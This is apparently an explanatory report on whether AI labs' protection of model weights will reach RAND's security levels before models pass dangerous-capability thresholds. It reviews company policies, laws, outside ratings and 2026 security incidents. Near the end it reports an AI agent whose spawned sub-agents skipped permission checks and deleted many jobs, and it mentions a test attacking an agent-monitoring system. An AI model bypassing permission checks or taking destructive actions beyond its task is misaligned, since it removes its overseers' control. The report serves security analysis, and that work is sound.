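# Will AI lab security keep pace with dangerous capabilities? Forecasting from the record of security and IT programmes

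## The question, the five security levels and the two dates

Several companies that build advanced AI have said they will protect their models against theft to a stated standard once those models gain certain dangerous abilities. The stronger kinds of protection take years to build, and new models arrive every few months. Much of the evidence for forecasting whether the protection will be ready in time comes from how long large security projects outside AI have taken and how far they overran their plans. A precise forecast needs a scale for security and a definition of "in time".

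### What a thief gets

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well, and any powerful enough set of computers can then use them to run the model. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage and are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

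So a thief needs far less than an honest competitor does. Nevo and colleagues name only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights: the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

Most of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model. Ordinary customers have no access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, which lets the developer filter out a request for help with a weapon, watch for suspicious patterns across thousands of requests, or close an account. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy keeps that training, but a thief can train the model further, which can undo the refusals.

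The developer also cannot recall a copy once it has leaked. By 2024 Nevo and colleagues had counted one such leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day. They cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, points out that a thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, while one who steals a research idea, such as a new training method, still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. The report gives research ideas a separate security scale, and a company may reasonably stand higher on one scale than on the other. The scale for weights is the one that matters for the companies' promises about theft of their models.

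### Why companies tied security to capability

The leading companies match a model's security to what it can do, rather than protecting every model as tightly as possible from the start. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 both take this approach to security and other safeguards. A capability threshold is a stated model ability, such as automating AI research, at which a company (or a law) calls for stronger protection.

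The main reason is that strong security is expensive and restricts how people work. Researchers like to work on the weights directly, and much of the popular software for debugging a model or studying its inner workings needs full access to them, which strong security takes away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the lowest two security levels to have little effect on a company's daily work, the third to constrain it noticeably, and the top two to change how the whole organisation operates. A company that accepted such limits years before its rivals would fall behind them, and it would gain almost nothing by protecting a weak model, since a thief could download something similar for free.

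Tying security to capability makes sense only if the company starts the security work well before its model reaches the threshold. To do that, it has to predict how fast the model will improve and how long the work will take.

### Five classes of attacker

To build their scale, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They first identified 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Many are familiar, such as software that nobody has updated, a password that an employee gives to a convincing caller, or a second copy of the data on a badly guarded server. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribing an engineer, tampering with a supplier's equipment or reading the faint signals that hardware gives off. The list even includes a military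 takeover of the building. An attacker usually needs only one open route, so excellent network security won't protect a company whose staff will take bribes.

They then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
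| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

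The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. These figures understate what states can do, because they cover only a single operation and leave out the infrastructure and access a state has already built. The insider in OC3 does not fit this budget scale, because a senior researcher who turns against the company has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has inside access.

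With the experts' help, the RAND team scored each attack vector for each class of attacker, from 1 (an operation using it has at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The team assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences, and counted an operation as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if it didn't complete the theft. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes (OC1 and OC2), 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Training an agent and getting that person hired scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

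### Five security levels

The team used the scores to help define the security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. They generally put a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses, then adjusted the result in several rounds of consultation. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

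An appendix to the report, RAND (2024), describes the measures in detail. The rules for handling the weights file show how the levels differ. At SL1, the company encrypts the weights and logs who opens them, but an employee may still keep a copy on a work laptop. At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, but staff can still read them there, and so can a criminal who has taken over an employee's account.

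At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. In one version, a researcher may run any program on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND warns that a compressed copy, or part of the model, might be nearly as useful to a thief, and advises companies to assume that the file is effectively a tenth of its real size or smaller. Copying a file a tenth of the size would still take nearly three decades.

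But that limit depends on software and covers only some of the routes to the weights. An intelligence agency may know of unreported flaws in common software. So at SL4 the company enforces the limit in hardware on every outside connection, for instance with cables that cannot carry more. At SL5 it keeps the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection.

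### Why two assessors can disagree

A level describes which attackers are likely to fail, and these measures are the experts' best guess at how to achieve that. RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could install every control on the list and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy, or it could reach the same protection by other means. The definitions of the higher levels are also worded more tentatively. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations.

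The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, tried to define the levels more precisely: a company is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker class to steal the weights in under two months. Dean used this definition to put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024 and thought that Google might be at SL3. Although the threshold is exact, the SL2 ratings rested on an assumption that about 1,000 employees at OpenAI and about as many at Anthropic worked with the weights in their daily research. An assessor who thought the insider controls were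 better could have chosen SL3 with equal confidence. Ratings are still approximate two years later; Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* account that places both companies "at or just below" the third level.

The 95% figure applies to one attempt. If twenty independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. Two assessors who agree on every technical fact may therefore still disagree if one is considering a single attack and the other a year of attacks.

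### The capability date, the security date and the gap

Whether security arrives "in time" depends on two dates. The capability date is when a lab first has a model past a given threshold, whether or not it releases that model. The security date is when the same lab reaches the security level called for at that threshold. If the security date is later, the gap is the time between the two dates. Otherwise, there is no gap.

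The capability date does not depend on when a model is released, because its weights can be stolen before then. The weights are on the company's servers from training onwards, including while the company holds the model back for safety testing. RAND lists training, research and internal use among the settings in which a company has to protect them.

A gap is a period of exposure, and it may pass without a theft because attackers may not try or may fail. But during the gap, the lab has less protection than the model requires, and improving security later cannot recover a copy that has already been stolen.

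Forecasting the gap requires four inputs: the lab's starting level, the remaining work, the usual overrun for that kind of work, and the capability date.

An invented case shows how the security levels and the two dates fit together. A lab has said that a model able to automate AI research calls for SL4. On 1 January 2027 the lab is at SL3, and its engineers plan to reach SL4 in 18 months, on 1 July 2028. The lab has its first model past the threshold on 1 October 2028. If the plan holds, the lab reaches SL4 three months before it has the model. But if such projects usually take 50% longer than planned, and this one does too, the work takes 27 months. The lab then reaches SL4 on 1 April 2029, six months after it has the model. Delaying the model's release until February 2029 would not shorten this gap, because the gap starts when the lab has the model, not when it releases it.

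Suppose a second assessor had looked at the same lab on 1 January 2027 and put it at SL2, with six more months of planned work to reach SL3. The plan is then two years long, the usual overrun stretches it to three, and the lab reaches SL4 on 1 January 2030. The gap is fifteen months instead of six, only because the second assessor judged the starting level differently. Nobody knows any of the four inputs exactly, so a real forecast has to give a range of possible gaps and the likelihood of each.

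## What security each company says its thresholds require

To judge whether a lab's security is late, a forecaster has to know what security the lab said it would need. Three leading American companies set this out in policies that each has revised at least once. The newest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). OpenAI promised to revise its framework in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

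### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's levels but also use their own labels. Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" is RAND's SL2 plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to counter insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. Anthropic's "ASL-3" is its own name for safeguards it already runs, though the label resembles RAND's SL3. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the security controls it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024. Staff would need a colleague's approval to access the weights, their computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would bait intruders. OpenAI requires "security controls" without tying them to a RAND level.

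| Company | Capability threshold | Security the company sets for itself | Security it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
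| Anthropic | Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Research projects on extreme security and full logging of critical work, with no stated level | Roughly SL4 |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | SL2+, or security it judges adequate | SL2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerating AI progress | SL3, or security it judges adequate | SL3 |
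| Google DeepMind | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | SL4, or security it judges adequate | SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Security controls, with no RAND level | None |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability in the same areas | Left open in the 2025 framework | None |

Anthropic has one more threshold, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It concerns sabotage by the model itself and has no standard against theft.

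The words "or security it judges adequate" give Google DeepMind wide discretion. A model past a threshold may go ahead if its weights have the recommended protection, or if the company decides that the existing protection is good enough, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google could therefore apply only SL3 security to a model that automates research and still comply with its own framework, if its rivals' models were no better protected.

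Google DeepMind sets its security levels partly according to who would benefit from a stolen model. It expects a model that helps with biological weapons to be most useful to groups with low or medium resources, and it doubts that such groups could carry out an OC3 theft. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but recommends only SL2+ because defenders could also use AI and stronger security would slow innovation. For a model that merely speeds up research, it recommends no more than SL3 because much of the speed-up would come from surrounding systems and workflows, which a thief would not get with the weights.

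OpenAI's policy is the hardest to test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, it was requiring its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra, and many research jobs were on hold until engineers could move them to more isolated systems. OpenAI was therefore setting the requirement when it already had the model. It confirmed the Critical classification in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September. Most of the measures OpenAI described also serve to contain the model, which overlaps with preventing theft of the weights but is a separate goal.

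### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its earlier policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For sufficiently capable models, those safeguards included an "ASL-4 Security Standard". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund equate this standard with RAND's SL4 and describe it as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". That phrase is ambiguous, because both OC4 and OC5 include states. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

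On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for novel biological weapons and for automated research, is now only a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. For automated research, its own plan includes "moonshot" projects that explore extreme security, logs of all critical development work, and published risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic could complete every item and still be well short of SL4. Version 3.4 keeps this arrangement.

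Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to notice that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

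Feasibility was also a factor. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks standards such as SL5 are not currently possible. RAND had warned in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. The difficulty of reaching SL5 is a reason not to promise it, but a much weaker reason to stop promising SL4.

Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold:

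- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay until it does.

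Third, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a single safeguard that a competitor has introduced if it could do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic is required to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its serious competitors are well protected. It therefore need not delay in a close race where at least one serious competitor is poorly protected. Neither of its promises to delay applies to a model that has passed only the biological threshold.

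### Was the rewrite a retreat?

Dropping the promise to pause weakened Anthropic's commitments on paper, but by less than it first appears, because the promise already had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and in 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They still see a downside to losing the promise, because they think breaking it would have drawn more public scrutiny than a published report admitting high risk will. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports.

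They are cautiously in favour, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They would have liked more firm commitments that cost little, such as a minimum staff or budget for the company's published safety goals, which include security. Such minimums would also help forecasters, because outsiders can check staffing and budgets more easily than a security level.

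Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

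So Anthropic will sometimes slow down for security even when no rule requires it. But the published passage mentions only "a higher standard" and gives no security level, so outsiders cannot tell whether the six weeks achieved their purpose.

### What the law requires

Neither of the two main sets of rules fixes a RAND level. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set their own security goal by naming the attackers they mean to stop. They must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others they should expect given what their models can do. A company could read that last category as covering foreign intelligence services, but the Code does not say which operations the company would have to withstand.

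California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Weights may be most valuable to a thief before release, but the law lets each developer decide how strongly to protect them, so a company that writes a weaker framework takes on a weaker legal duty.

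The document with legal force may also be separate from a company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stronger rules, under which developers would protect their whole development environment against insiders and outsiders, test their defences regularly, and share the details with a government agency on request. CyberScoop reports that Amodei goes further and favours blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. If a law like that set a clear security level and the government enforced it, a lab could not train a model before the protection was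 ready, so there could be no gap at the thresholds the law covered.

### SL4 or SL5 for automated research

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both chose SL4 for a model that can automate AI research. The case for SL5 is that no lower level is meant to stop the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5), and a model that can do the work of a leading AI lab is an obvious target for them. Google DeepMind warns that such a model could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach much stronger systems, and the governments that can run OC5 operations are among those most likely to have the computing power.

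Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft will not help any group of users cause a catastrophe, including users with support from "top-tier states". It estimates that this would take roughly SL4, but RAND does not expect SL4 to stop those states' most determined efforts, so the recommendation and the estimate are in some tension.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* includes a more modest request for at least "SL5 optionality" and a plan. Presumably this means doing enough early work that a company could still move to SL5 if necessary. This seems sensible for a lab that isn't sure which level it will need, because it can postpone the most disruptive changes without losing years of preparation that it couldn't make up later.

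The best argument for SL4 is that labs might reach it in time. SL5 requires isolated networks. In May, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it was sceptical these were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its scepticism may be weakening. But running finished models in isolation is much easier than doing all of a lab's research that way.

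Another objection applies to SL4 as well. Google DeepMind argues that its recommended levels are of "limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them, since a thief who fails at one lab can try another. As a hypothetical example, suppose three labs have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 49%. If one lab cuts its risk to 2%, the chance falls to 37%, or by less if attackers turn to the other two. If all three cut their risk to 2%, it falls to 6%.

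So one lab's effort helps somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from joint action. The objection also assumes that the three models are equally good. When one lab is well ahead, thieves have no substitute for its model, and its security determines whether anyone else gets that capability early. Anthropic accepts this in its promise about having a clear lead. That promise may not apply often, since Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

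The two camps are partly answering different questions. SL5 is the better standard for stopping the most likely serious thief, while SL4 is more realistic for a company to build before the model arrives. A lab that reaches SL4 on time may meet its stated requirement and still be exposed to the most capable states.

### Which requirement a forecast should test

A lab can close a gap by improving its security or by lowering the requirement. The hypothetical lab in the previous section reaches SL4 six months after it first has a model that automates research. If it rewrites its policy shortly before the model arrives and makes SL4 a recommendation for the industry, it has no gap under its own rules, even though its defences are the same.

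Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about once every four months. Seven of those revisions changed a capability threshold or the security standards, and the other, in April 2026, dealt with external review. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times in under two years. At those rates, Anthropic would revise its policy about four times during an 18-month security project, and Google DeepMind would revise its framework about twice.

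Some revisions strengthen the requirement and others weaken it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to leave out sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks when it introduced SL2+ in April 2026, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Forecasters therefore can't infer from an upcoming revision alone that the target will get easier.

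Rewording a threshold can also change the date when models reach it. In February 2026 Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 has two tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is whether the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. Double the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

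The word "expects" has already made a difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models. Its assessment that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold was dated one day earlier. The declaration does not determine the capability date, which depends on the lab actually having a model past the threshold.

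A forecast should therefore name the document, its date and the exact commitment. For example, it could ask when Anthropic will reach RAND's SL4 for the weights of any model that meets the automated-research threshold, with both the security level and the threshold as they appear in version 3.4 of 8 July 2026. Later revisions to the document would not change the answer. The chance that Anthropic lowers the requirement first is also worth estimating, but separately, so that a change of wording never counts as an improvement in security.

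## How secure the labs are now

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees but not foreign intelligence services. Anthropic disputes the reviews, but its own published account of its security suggests nearly the same level.

### The December reviews

According to Faisal's summary of the newspaper's story, the rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the labs describe and what they spend on security. Reuters could not independently verify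 the story.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) also reports Rosen's view that, for better protection, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Rosen wants the US government to help by sharing classified assessments of the threat.

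EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) distinguishes the rating, which applies to each company as a whole, from the warning about state hackers, which concerns the AI systems themselves. The distinction matters because one company can protect different models very differently. Early in 2026, for example, customers could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A separate version of Claude for the US government ran only on isolated networks, for people with security clearances. A thief would target the least protected copy of the best model, so a single rating for the company should reflect the security of that copy, not the average across all copies.

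Anthropic replied that RAND had conducted the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection, but it is mainly a reason to be less certain about the rating, because the errors could go either way. Outside reviewers will miss controls that the company doesn't disclose, which makes their rating too low, but they will also miss forgotten copies of the weights and employees with more access than they need, which makes it too high.

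### What Anthropic reports about itself

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the protection of models under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal these models' weights. That is a modest claim, because most attackers are amateurs and ordinary criminals. The attackers it excluded are more informative:

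- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unreported software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

Despite its name, the last category doesn't depend on skill, so it would include a researcher with no hacking experience whose job involved working with the weights. RAND counts a disgruntled employee among the OC3 attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic's stated protection falls short of SL3 on insiders, though it roughly matches SL3 on crime syndicates and corporate spies. Anthropic's account is close to what the *Financial Times* reported ten months later, and it comes from people who did have access to the internal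 systems.

Anthropic also named ten notable security controls. Four make a stolen login less useful. Staff sign in with physical security keys, only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights, users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. Two more, which Anthropic had planned in October 2024, allow only approved software on staff devices and require a colleague's approval for access to the weights. Cloud settings prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the protected area. Anthropic also separates networks of different sensitivity, monitors activity centrally for anomalies, and limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments.

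Several of these measures resemble RAND's SL3 measures, but we can't tell from a short description how strong they are. For example, the usefulness of the limit on outgoing data depends almost entirely on how low it is, and Anthropic did not give the number. Copying a large model would take centuries at the hourly limit in RAND's SL3 example, but at ten gigabytes an hour a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in a little over eight days.

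Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls and much the same excluded attackers. The public version of the February report marked redacted material on one control, but in August Anthropic redacted caveats on six without identifying which. The extra caveats might mean the controls have more exceptions than before, or only that Anthropic documented the exceptions more carefully.

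Over the same months, the models became much more valuable to steal. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the improvement between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview to the progress of several ordinary releases. By August, Anthropic also had a somewhat more capable model that it planned to use only internally. The protection may have improved too, but the published list is not detailed enough to show whether it did.

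Faisal reports that Anthropic called its security for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 not good enough. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states using new attack methods, and that it was investing heavily to become able to do so. Anthropic can speak with authority only about itself, but the December reviews give no reason to think OpenAI is an exception.

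Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons given in the commentary. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers gain skill faster than the company can respond. And as Anthropic makes it harder to get a model's abilities by legitimate means, such as training a rival on Claude's answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A company's security level depends on which attackers it can stop, so the level can fall even if the company never removes a control.

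In its February report, Anthropic treated theft mainly as a way for small groups to get help with chemical or biological weapons. It judged that risk low partly because such groups would struggle to steal the weights themselves, and could get them from a more capable thief only if that thief spread the model widely without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This argument is much weaker for a model that automates AI research, because a state could use such a model itself and would have good reason to keep it secret.

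### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The evidence on the other two companies is thinner. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan argues for giving many kinds of defenders access to capable models, which has little bearing on how well the company protects its own models. The isolation measures it introduced for Astra in August are more relevant, but the December reviews did not place the company clearly above SL3.

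The December ratings did not cover Google DeepMind, and the levels in the company's safety framework are targets, not measurements of current protection. Dean's 2024 estimate that Google might be at SL3 is two years old. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier companies in general as broadly equivalent to SL3.

Earlier outside estimates were lower. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs and found very weak protection against spies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at SL2 to SL3. In December 2024 Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2. If that estimate and the December 2026 reviews are comparable, each company has gained at most about one level in two years. The comparison is rough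 because different people made the two judgements and Dean used a stricter definition than RAND's.

### What the 2026 break-ins reveal

Several known security failures in 2026 bear on the level, though none of them is a known theft of weights.

*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) describes a break-in by three security researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India. By headcount, they fall between RAND's OC2 (a single professional) and OC3 (a team of ten), but they also had help from an advanced AI model, which RAND's 2024 scale did not allow for. If a team like that had reached the weights, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI was at SL3. But a lab at SL3 should have further barriers around the weights, so breaking into the company is only one step towards stealing its model. The break-in is therefore moderate evidence against a full SL3 rating and weak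 evidence that OpenAI is as low as SL2.

At Anthropic, a few contractors working for data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access was possible for several weeks, and extended to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes.

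The contractors could query the model but could not copy it. They took no weights or customer data and did not breach Anthropic's core networks. But Anthropic responded quickly only after someone told it about the misuse, which its own monitoring had missed for weeks. An attacker could steal a model's weights in that time unless the lab strictly limited outgoing data.

In October, people testing Anthropic's defences got into its Slack, the chat service its staff use, through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls this the scariest of the recent hacks and notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on Slack. Staff messages could help an attacker learn who has access to the model weights and impersonate a colleague. They may also contain research ideas. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a similar case from 2023, when a hacker reportedly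 got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Neither case shows that the intruders could have reached the weights.

Another failure involved no intruder. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but it acknowledged in its August report that monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers. The agent was not trying to steal anything, and Anthropic thinks it meant to delete only its own jobs. The incident matters for judging the security level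 because an insider's software worked unmonitored in a sensitive area, the same weakness that keeps Anthropic from claiming full SL3.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A company knows its own systems best, but it has an incentive to describe them favourably and can be mistaken. In February Anthropic listed the people who could use its models without its biological filters: up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, the users of its government product, and "a few hundred" others. It later discovered that the filters had been off for all its human feedback vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that would have recorded what they caught. The filters do not protect weights, but a company could be wrong about a weight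 control in the same way.

Outside checks on these reports are still limited. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not. Mowshowitz still thinks better of the company for disclosing so much, provided it has not left out the worst. An admission of weakness deserves more trust than a claim of strength because a company gains less by inventing a weakness, so the list of excluded attackers is better evidence than the list of controls.

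Outside reviewers have less reason to flatter the company, but they may have views of their own. Rosen and Neuberger both want the government to do more, and a low rating supports that case. Reviewers who rely on interviews, as Gladstone apparently did, may also hear most from unhappy employees. Giving reviewers more access to the company would do more to make their ratings accurate than greater independence alone.

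A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, can supply some of that access. In February and March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A successful test proves that a route exists, but a failed one proves much less, because testers have limited time and cannot bribe an engineer or tamper with a supplier's hardware, as an intelligence agency might. Successful attacks are also more newsworthy, so public reports probably make security look somewhat worse than the full set of tests would.

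The record of actual thefts has the opposite bias. A lab with no known theft may have good security, but it may also have missed a theft, or nobody may have tried hard to steal from it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. It would therefore be unwise to assume that few have tried to steal from the labs.

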